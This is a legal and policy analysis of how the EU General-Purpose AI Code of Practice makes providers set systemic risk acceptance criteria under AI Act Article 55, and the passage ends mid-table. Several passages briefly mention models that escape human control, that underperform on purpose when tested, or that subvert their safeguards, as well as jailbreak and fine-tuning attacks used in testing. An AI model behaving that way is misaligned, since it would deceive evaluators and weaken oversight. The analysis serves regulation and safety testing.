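# Systemic risk acceptance criteria in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: legal basis, drafting and legal force

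## What the AI Act requires for systemic risks, and why a code was written

In the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, systemic risk acceptance criteria are tests that the developer of a highly capable AI model sets in advance and later uses to decide whether the model's most serious risks are low enough to go ahead with it. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary aid to complying with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act is binding. Its Article 55 requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the article sets no test for whether those risks are acceptable.

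Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models, through its AI Office, which also organised the drafting of the Code. The rules apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free or the company is based outside the EU.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn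 text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The figure is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers need not follow the guidelines, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

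Some of these models are classified as having systemic risk, which can happen in two ways under Article 51. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In practice, notification can be due before training ends, or even before it starts, because companies allocate their computing power well ahead.

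The second route is designation. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by a delegated act. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the number dates from 2023, that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The European Commission's online factsheet *General-purpose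 AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Until the threshold changes, more companies will come under Article 55 each year, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the provider must produce the evidence. The Commission does not accept safeguards, built or planned, as a reason to leave a model out of the class, because it considers that the model still poses systemic risks. Safeguards count only towards the provider's duties under Article 55. Classification therefore depends on how powerful the model is, not on the risk that remains after mitigation. Any standard in the Act for how much mitigation is enough must be in the duties themselves.

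### How the Act defines the risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which excludes hazards that any software might present. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

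The article does not list these risks. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports examples the Commission gave when enforcement began in August 2026: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, and dangers to fundamental rights. The only measure of size in the definition is the word "significant", which determines which risks a provider has to deal with, but not how much of a risk may remain afterwards.

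### The four duties of Article 55(1)

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk get no such relief, and Article 55(1) gives them four further duties. In substance, following the paraphrase in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must:

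- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, and the sources of those risks, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
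- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Point (b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, is the broadest of the four and the least detailed. It sets no level to which the provider must reduce a risk, whereas point (d) at least requires "adequate" protection. It also does not specify whether a provider whose mitigation falls short must hold the model back, must withdraw it, or may go on selling it while it keeps trying to reduce the risk.

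Suppose a provider finds that its model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It trains the model to refuse such requests, tests it again, and finds that one determined attempt in fifty still succeeds. The provider has assessed and mitigated the risk, but point (b) does not specify how much mitigation is enough to release the model.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, add a little detail. Recital 114 requires providers to "continuously assess and mitigate" systemic risks and to take appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts that lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the first phase of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. It therefore expects providers to manage systemic risks long before a product exists. It also expects more thorough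 measures at regular intervals and "before key decisions", and expects all measures to be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks.

Proportionality implies some weighing of effort against danger, but it is a standard for the measures. A provider could meet it and still be left with a large risk that no proportionate measure removes. The guidelines are also weak evidence of what the Code's drafters had to work from, because the Commission published them on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code.

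One argument for such open wording is that detailed rules for a technology that changes this fast would soon be out of date. A general duty also lets each provider find the cheapest effective way to meet it and leaves the authority room to respond to new problems. But neither side knows in advance what counts as compliance. Somebody had to supply that detail, and the legislators had left themselves very little time to do it.

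### Why the detail went into a code

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It dealt with banned practices and with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in regulated products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the two legislators moved quickly to address general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a more detailed measure under the main law. The European Parliament wanted general principles for all AI and specific statutory duties for what it called foundation models. Neither side's text provided for codes of practice.

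The codes were added to the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording of a law. No public record shows who proposed them. The most likely origin is an informal paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", possibly followed by European standards. The Act partly keeps this mix of obligation and self-regulation. No provider has to sign a code, but one that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

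EU product law usually spells out broad duties in harmonised standards. European standardisation organisations write these by consensus at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, a stronger legal benefit than any code of practice brings. The Act treats codes for general-purpose models as a stopgap until such a standard exists, and the Commission had not requested one when the Code appeared.

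Experience with high-risk systems suggests that the wait could be long. Work on standards for those systems has been delayed. Recital 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reproduces Parliament's adopted text of an amendment to the Act, lists this delay among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instructs the Commission to request further standards for high-risk systems without undue delay. It contains no such instruction for general-purpose models, and it does not change Articles 51 and 55 or the definition of systemic risk.

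Article 56 sets out how a code is drawn up. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, and aims to ensure that the code covers the obligations in Article 53 (for all general-purpose models) and Article 55. Providers and national authorities may take part, while civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models may support the work. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a finished code was adequate, and the Commission could give it "general validity" across the Union by an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council replaced the paragraph containing these rules in July 2026. The Commission now assesses adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer give a code general validity. If the drafting had failed in 2025, the Commission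 could have written common rules itself, so providers who feared what those rules might contain had good reason to take part.

### The Code and its timetable

The legislators set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The drafters missed it by just over two months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code |
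| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their findings that the Code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin |
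| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

On 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluation (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission has not named the companies that received them.

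The Code has three chapters. Two, Transparency and Copyright, cover the duties of all providers of general-purpose models under Article 53. The third and by far the longest, Safety and Security, is for providers of models with systemic risk and spells out their duties under Article 55. The Commission lets companies sign the chapters separately, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only Safety and Security.

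That chapter sets out a cycle, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises commitment by commitment. A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model and analyses them, using evaluations and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. It must complete this process before placing the model on the market. Other commitments deal with security, incident reporting and documents for the AI Office.

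Most of this has a clear basis in Article 55(1). The evaluations correspond to point (a), the safeguards to point (b), the incident reports to point (c) and the security measures to point (d). The basis for the decision in the middle of the cycle, whether to accept the risks, is less clear. Commitment 4 requires a signatory to define its acceptance criteria beforehand, justify them, and proceed with the model only if the risks meet them. The Code thus turns a duty to mitigate risks into a duty to define which risks are acceptable, although none of the four points mentions criteria, acceptance or a decision not to proceed.

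## How the final Code makes providers decide whether a risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1 of Commitment 4, a signatory sets its acceptance criteria and applies them to its model. Under Measure 4.2, it goes ahead with the model or holds it back, depending on the result. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires the signatory to set out the criteria in its Framework, a standing document about its methods, and to record in a separate Model Report how it applied them to a particular model.

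A signatory must set its criteria before it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but not necessarily before it trains the model. It must confirm its Framework, meaning approve it through the company's own process, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company can take two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a training run will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If it is writing its first Framework, it could therefore settle its criteria six weeks after learning this, when the run may be well advanced. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

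### What the signatory already knows

Before it reaches Commitment 4, a signatory must identify the systemic risks its model carries. Commitment 2 puts the four specified systemic risks on every signatory's list. To find others, the signatory starts from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk and checks which of them its model could cause. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The signatory also writes scenarios of how the harm from each listed risk could happen. Measure 4.1 later requires acceptance criteria only for the risks on this list.

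Commitment 3 covers risk analysis. The signatory tests the model, collects outside information such as incident records and expert opinion, and models how each scenario might unfold. It then estimates "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be in numbers or words. Samwald and colleagues give examples that include a score of "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, and a grid of percentages and damage in euros.

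The company now has information about what the model can do and about how likely and how bad the resulting harm would be. Measure 4.1 ties the acceptance criteria to capabilities rather than to an amount of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain number of deaths.

### Setting the tiers

For each risk on its list, the signatory defines systemic risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though the signatory may add the model's behavioural tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

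METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such tiers. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, wrote this template from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. METR does not recommend the template or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A model reaches the first tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier uses challenges that would take 40 hours. Capability tiers are practical because a developer can test for them before release, whereas any harm shows up only afterwards.

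The drawback, as METR notes, is that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity to do damage in the real world. A model that does well on hacking puzzles might still be of little use to a criminal gang, and one that does badly might be very useful for one step of an attack that the puzzles leave out. In the Code's glossary a tier "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk", but the provider has to show that the capability and the level of risk do correspond.

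A Framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if a new model passes the highest tier for a risk, the company has to define another. METR's template has a single tier for chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if it substantially helps non-experts to cause mass casualties. METR says that any company whose models have already reached that tier needs a second, and suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

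Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are not suitable. For instance, a company worried about privacy might set a limit on how often its model reproduces personal details from its training data, which concerns the model's behaviour more than its capabilities.

That exception does not apply to manipulation, the specified risk for which a measurable tier is probably hardest to write. METR's template contains at least one tier for each of the other three specified risks. For harmful manipulation, it lists safeguards but leaves the tier's definition blank, with a note that the developer should supply a measurable one. A signatory must define that tier and cannot use a different type of criterion instead.

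### Why reaching a tier does not make a risk unacceptable

Under the final text, reaching a systemic risk tier does not in itself make a model's risk unacceptable. Measure 1.1(2)(b) requires the Framework to describe, at a high level, which safety and security mitigations the company would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". There would be little point in planning these safeguards if reaching a tier already made the risk unacceptable. Measure 4.1 also requires only one unreached tier for each risk, which implies that models may reach others.

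In a typical Framework, the company's ordinary safeguards are enough for a model below a given tier. Once the model reaches that tier, the risk is acceptable only if the company has put stronger safeguards in place and they work. At METR's first cyber tier, for example, a developer must verify the identity of users who want advanced hacking functions, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. At the second tier, it must restrict such functions to highly vetted users and cap how much they can use them. The Code also allows, but does not require, a company to set a tier at which it would stop because no safeguard could make the risk acceptable.

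Under Appendix 3.3, the more an acceptance determination depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the signatory must test that safeguard. The tests must include deliberate attempts to defeat it, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its restraints).

A model that has reached no tier is not automatically acceptable. If a signatory sets its lowest tier too high, a dangerous model can fall below it. Measure 4.1 addresses this by also requiring the signatory to describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and to justify how that use "ensures" that they are.

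Without the duty to justify, Commitment 4 would be circular. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as those the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the chapter doesn't define "acceptable" separately, so any risk that passed the company's test would be acceptable by definition. Justifying the test means showing that it is good enough, which requires some standard outside the test.

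It is much less clear what that standard might be. The glossary defines "appropriate", the word Measure 4.1 applies to tiers, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. The AI Office could use these provisions to object to a tier that bears no relation to the danger, or that lags well behind what researchers and leading companies know how to do. The provisions would be of little help against a provider that had used the best available methods and then chosen to tolerate a lot of risk.

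### The safety margin

When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin, because every number in the process could be wrong. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if the tests did not bring out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
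- the effectiveness of the safeguards, which users may circumvent or disable, and which the model itself may subvert.

A language model often performs much better with more computing time, additional tools or carefully written instructions, so a tester who leaves these out gets a score that is too low. Specialists call this under-elicitation. A model might also underperform on purpose if it detects that it is being tested. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques against both problems, and to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant criminals or other misusers could. The margin is meant to cover any error that remains.

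The size of that error depends partly on who did the testing. Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model as well. If a signatory searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Providers do not have to express the margin as a number. In METR's template, the developer promises margins that account for all three areas, using words close to the Code's own, but gives no figures. A reader of such a Framework would not know how close a model could come to a tier before the developer treated it as having reached that tier. The Model Report has to be more specific because it must include details of the margins the developer used.

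### Proceeding, restricting or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model, place it on the market or use it only if the signatory has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, treats this as a condition for development, release and use. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it only as a condition for release.

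The wording supports the broader reading, under which the commitment to stop applies throughout development. The glossary counts a company's own use of a model as "use", so the rule covers models that are never released. But the chapter's timetable fits release much better than training. Signatories must complete the full assessment, including the acceptance determination, before they place a model on the market, and again at certain points after that. During development they need only run lighter tests, at trigger points they choose, and investigate further if the results warrant it. METR's template, for example, includes such a test each time the model's effective computing power doubles. A company would therefore stop a training run under Measure 4.2 only if the results of a lighter test led it to investigate further.

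If the signatory finds that the risks are not acceptable, it must take appropriate measures to make them so before it proceeds. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon cease to be acceptable. The measure names three things that it will do:

- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (through licence terms, for example), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
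- add safety or security mitigations under Commitments 5 and 6;
- identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

The words "as necessary" let the signatory choose among the market measures. A company that discovers a problem in a released model might take the model offline, or might only block public access to the dangerous function while it works on a repair. The measure sets no deadline for the repair and no limit on the number of rounds. It also has no exception for a company whose competitors have already released an equally dangerous model.

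A provider can hardly recall a model whose parameters anyone can download, because it cannot delete other people's copies. It therefore has to judge correctly before release whether the risk is acceptable. For this reason, METR's template rules out releasing the parameters of any model that reaches its tier for chemical and biological weapons.

Commitments 5 and 6 cover mitigations, and Commitment 4 sets the goal for both. Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". These range from removing hazardous material from the training data to giving access only to vetted users at first. Commitment 6 has the same goal for risks that would arise if someone stole or leaked the model. The chapter requires some specific security practices, such as encrypting the model's parameters in storage, or alternatives that achieve the same objective.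 For the most part, though, mitigation is sufficient when the remaining risk passes the signatory's own acceptance test, so a lax test weakens both commitments.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a signatory's Framework sets a tier for cyber offence at a score of 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill. The company's new model scores 48. From past experience, the company estimates that outsiders with time and good tools could get up to 10 points more out of a model than its own testers did. It expects improvements after release to add another 5.

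| | Points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 48 |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | 10 |
| Allowance for later improvement | 5 |
| Score used in the decision | 63 |
| Tier | 60 |

The company treats the tier as reached, although the model's measured score is 12 points below it. For models at this tier, the Framework calls for refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks for users who want advanced hacking functions, and stronger protection against theft. The company has completed only the refusal training so far. It finds the cyber risk unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 applies. It postpones the release, adds the missing safeguards and starts the assessment again.

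In the second round the adjusted score is still 63, because filters and identity checks do not make the model worse at hacking, and the company's evaluators test a version without them to see what it can do. The company now has to decide whether these safeguards are good enough. Suppose its Framework requires that no more than one determined attack in 200 gets past them. Testers succeed once in 500 attempts. As the safety margin for safeguards, the company doubles that rate to allow for tricks nobody has tried yet, which gives one in 250. The cyber risk is now acceptable under the company's criteria. Before it can release the model, the company still has to reach the same conclusion about every other risk on its list and about the overall risk.

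Small choices by the company can change the outcome. The company might be able to defend an allowance of either 6 or 10 points for weak elicitation. If it had chosen 6 instead of 10, the adjusted score would have been 59, the model would have stayed below the tier, and the Framework would not have called for the additional safeguards.

The same goes for the limit on successful attacks. Article 55 alone did not settle whether a provider could release a model that still helped with a biological weapon in one determined attempt out of fifty. Under Commitment 4, the answer depends on the provider's Framework. A limit of one in 200 would keep the model off the market. With a limit of one in 20, the provider could double the measured rate as a safety margin and still release it.

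### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office does not approve the decision in advance, but the signatory must give the Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the signatory decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced that decision.

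If the AI Office considers that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim report without delay. The interim report has few required contents, but they include the signatory's reasons for proceeding. The signatory can therefore submit its test results and the description of its safeguards after release, but not its case that the risks are acceptable.

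After release, a signatory must also monitor its model, partly to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting a risk, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report. Such grounds can include serious incidents, near misses and new tools that extend what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

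Measure 1.1 also requires the Framework to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. The company and the AI Office can use the forecast to see how much time there is to prepare the next set of safeguards. The forecast also makes it harder for the company to argue later, under Measure 4.2, that it could not have foreseen an unacceptable risk.

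### What the text leaves to the provider

The Code does not set the level of any tier, so the level can vary widely. In August 2025, METR's template set its tier for automated AI research at machine learning projects that take an expert eight hours. The November version raised this to 40 hours. Both versions are attempts to write a Framework under the same final Code, and Measure 4.1 provides no way to determine which level is right.

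The Code also does not set the size of the safety margin or a method for calculating it. The invented company above added its two allowances together, which assumes that both errors occur in full at the same time. Another company might combine them statistically and get a smaller total.

The provider also has to judge the overall risk, which may be the hardest part of the measure to carry out. METR points out that the Code requires the provider to have a method for this but does not prescribe one. Suppose each of the four specified risks had a one per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9 per cent, so a provider could find each risk acceptable but the total too high. The risks are not independent, however. A model that has escaped human control might well carry out cyberattacks, and the chapter notes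 that one systemic risk can trigger others. Capability tiers make the overall risk harder to judge because they have no common unit, so a provider cannot add a hacking score to a measure of persuasiveness.

The Code gives no figure for how much harm is tolerable. A complete answer would need both a severity and a probability. METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons includes a severity, weapons that could kill more than 100 people, but no probability. METR also cites a published framework for managing AI risk that gives an example of an overall tolerance: a yearly chance of no more than 10 per cent that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A signatory's Framework could adopt a limit in that form, a stricter one, or none, because the Code does not require signatories to express the harm they accept in such terms.

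Providers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves, as CSET acknowledges, and Measure 1.3 lets them update their Frameworks. The measure does not expressly prevent a signatory from raising a tier while preparing a launch, so CSET is only partly right to argue that providers cannot loosen the level near a release because they have to define it beforehand. A company that raised a tier would have to record in a changelog how and why it changed the Framework, give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, and justify the new tier as fully as the old one. These requirements should discourage a company from changing its criteria just to release one model, but they are weaker than a ban.

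One reason for leaving so much open is that a number in the Code would have been largely guesswork if nobody can reliably convert a test score into an amount of harm, and new models might have made it meaningless within a year. Another is the small number of providers the drafters had in mind. The chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 would be subject to these obligations, in a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs. The AI Office can read that many Frameworks closely and question each one, but it would find comparison far more difficult with a hundred providers, each using its own tiers and margins.

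The AI Office could also narrow the gaps without a new Code by publishing guidance on tiers or margins. Under one recital, signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code coherently.

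## Whether a duty to mitigate includes a duty to define acceptable risk

Each of the ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security Chapter opens with a note of its legal basis in the AI Act. For Commitment 4, Samwald and colleagues cite only Article 55(1). For every other commitment, they cite at least one more provision, such as recital 114 for safety mitigations or Article 56(5) for the Framework. They do not specify which of the four points of Article 55(1) they mean, but only point (b), the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, is broad enough to cover this commitment. The legal case for acceptance criteria therefore depends mainly on what "assess" and "mitigate" include.

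A code may contain more than the Act requires. Under Article 56(2), reproduced in DATUREX's *Codes of practice*, the authorities must aim for codes that cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", and signing a code is voluntary. The drafters were therefore probably free to propose acceptance criteria whatever Article 55 means. It is less clear whether Article 55 itself obliges a provider to define acceptable risk. This matters most to providers that have not signed, because they need to know whether their own way of complying has to include criteria.

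### How a duty to mitigate could imply a limit

The simplest argument for acceptance criteria is that mitigation has to stop somewhere. No known safeguard brings the risk from a highly capable model to zero, so a provider that releases such a model has at some point decided to add no more safeguards. If it stops when one determined attack in fifty still succeeds, it has accepted that rate, whether or not it wrote the number down. On this view, Commitment 4 requires the provider to make a decision it would make anyway, but to make it openly and before the pressure of a launch.

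This shows that every provider accepts some risk, but not that it must first decide how much risk is acceptable. A provider that has set no limit in advance might still stop adding safeguards because it has run out of ones that work, or because the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

The drafters relied instead on the word "assess". In the chapter's glossary, systemic risk assessment covers identifying the risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable. ISO, the international standards body, also defines risk assessment as a process that ends by comparing the risk with criteria. This reading has some support in EU case law. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a case about pesticides that harm bees, the EU's General Court described risk assessment as a scientific exercise combined with a decision on what level of risk is unacceptable for society.

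But that judgment concerned assessments by the EU institutions, which were responsible for setting the level of acceptable risk. Under the Code, a company sets it. The case therefore supports the drafters' view of what "assess" can mean but counts against leaving the assessment to companies. The word's meaning also varies across EU law. The EU's general food law treats risk assessment as purely scientific and leaves the weighing of options to a separate stage, risk management.

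Article 56(2)(d) includes measures for the "assessment and management" of systemic risks among the things a code should cover. The measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Management is a wider term than mitigation, and normally includes deciding which risks to tolerate. In an online answer about AI agents, the European Commission likewise describes providers of these models as "subject to risk management obligations".

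Article 56(2)(d) arguably supports Commitment 4 better than Article 55(1) alone, but the drafters cite it only in a recital on proportionality, where they conclude that the level of scrutiny and the detail of documentation should match the risk. They may have been right to be cautious, because Article 56 is addressed to the authorities that oversee the drafting of codes and imposes no duty on providers. Proportionality also requires a company to put more effort into a grave risk than a slight one, but the company can do this by comparing the two risks with each other rather than with a limit.

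Recital 114 is weaker still on this point. Under the full text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, providers should assess and mitigate risks by, for example, "putting in place risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". These examples concern who in the company is responsible for what, although a risk-management policy would normally also address how much risk is too much. A recital can help to interpret a duty, but it cannot create one. The recital is more useful on timing. Providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and there would be little reason for this timing if the results had no bearing on the release.

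The last argument for criteria rests on an enforcement rule, Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The legislators evidently thought that some models would be too dangerous to leave on the market, so the Act contains an unstated limit. A sensible provider would try to work out where that limit lies before releasing a model, but that does not necessarily mean it is legally obliged to.

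### What the rules for high-risk systems suggest

The legislators did write an acceptance test elsewhere in the Act, for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), a provider's measures must be such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Together, the two paragraphs closely resemble Measure 4.1 of the Code, which also includes a separate judgment on overall risk.

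Article 55 does not require that risk be acceptable. The regulation does require this elsewhere, so the objection is that the legislators chose not to require it of model providers. This *a contrario* argument is the best textual argument against Commitment 4.

This argument assumes, however, that the difference in wording was deliberate, which is open to some doubt. The Commission drafted Article 9 well before anyone wrote the rules on general-purpose models, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes the "hasty incorporation" of systemic risk into the Act at a late stage. Drafters working that quickly may never have compared the new chapter's wording with Article 9. The two provisions also differ in type, since Article 9 sets out a whole risk management system over ten paragraphs, whereas the duty to mitigate systemic risk takes up a single clause, with the detail left to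 codes.

The argument from silence can also exclude too many duties. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to use what they learn from monitoring after release. Article 55(1)(b) does not mention monitoring, but few people would conclude that a model provider may ignore its product once it is on sale, and recital 114 expressly expects post-market monitoring. However, the recital also gives the argument some support, because the legislators used it to fill several gaps in Article 55 but did not add anything about acceptable risk.

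The legislators may also have deliberately chosen not to require companies to define acceptable risk. Palumbo (2025) points out in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* that, unlike most product safety law, the law on systemic risk protects undefined and politically contested interests, such as "society as a whole". A manufacturer can say how often a heart valve may fail, but it is much less clear how much damage to society would be acceptable, or why a company should decide this. This explanation is incomplete, because Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, which are hardly easier to measure.

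The comparison with Article 9 shows at most that Article 55 has no explicit acceptance test. A provider can't determine from the comparison what would count as enough mitigation.

### Whether a provider must hold a model back

Measure 4.2, which lets a signatory proceed only if the risks are acceptable, needs more legal support than the criteria do. A provider that reduces a risk has mitigated it in the ordinary sense, even if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A ban on proceeding in that case is a different kind of obligation, and EU legislators normally state such bans explicitly. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, for instance, requires businesses to sell only safe products, but Article 55 has no comparable sentence.

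Defenders of the measure can rightly reply that holding a model back is itself a form of mitigation. Point (b) covers risks from placing a model on the market, and the surest way to reduce those is to delay the release or limit access. Where no safeguard works, it may be the only way. But this makes withholding one of the provider's options, whereas Measure 4.2 makes it compulsory above a certain level of risk. The reply justifies that obligation only if Article 55 contains such a level, which is the point in dispute.

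Opponents also rely on Article 93. They can argue that because the Act gives the Commission the power to take a model off the market, the decision belongs to the Commission and the provider has no duty to make it first. This is not very convincing, because authorities across Europe can recall cars and toys that manufacturers already had a duty not to sell. Similarly, for high-risk AI systems, Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and national authorities can order the same. However, Article 20 does not apply to general-purpose models, and their chapter has no equivalent.

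### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

If Article 55 does not require a limit, its duty to mitigate can be read in at least two other ways. One comes from British health and safety law, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer has to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer can therefore decide when to stop adding precautions without declaring a tolerable number of accidents.

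The "reasonably practicable" standard has survived a challenge in EU law. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of their workers, and the Commission took the United Kingdom to court for qualifying that duty with the phrase. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached the directive. If the phrase could qualify a duty to *ensure* safety, it should be possible to read a duty to *mitigate* risk as qualified in the same way. That reading also fits the proportionality requirement in Article 56(2)(d).

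The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose that, ignoring safety margins, a provider's acceptance criterion allows at most one successful attack in 200.

| Situation | Under the acceptance criterion | Under "reasonably practicable" |
|---|---|---|
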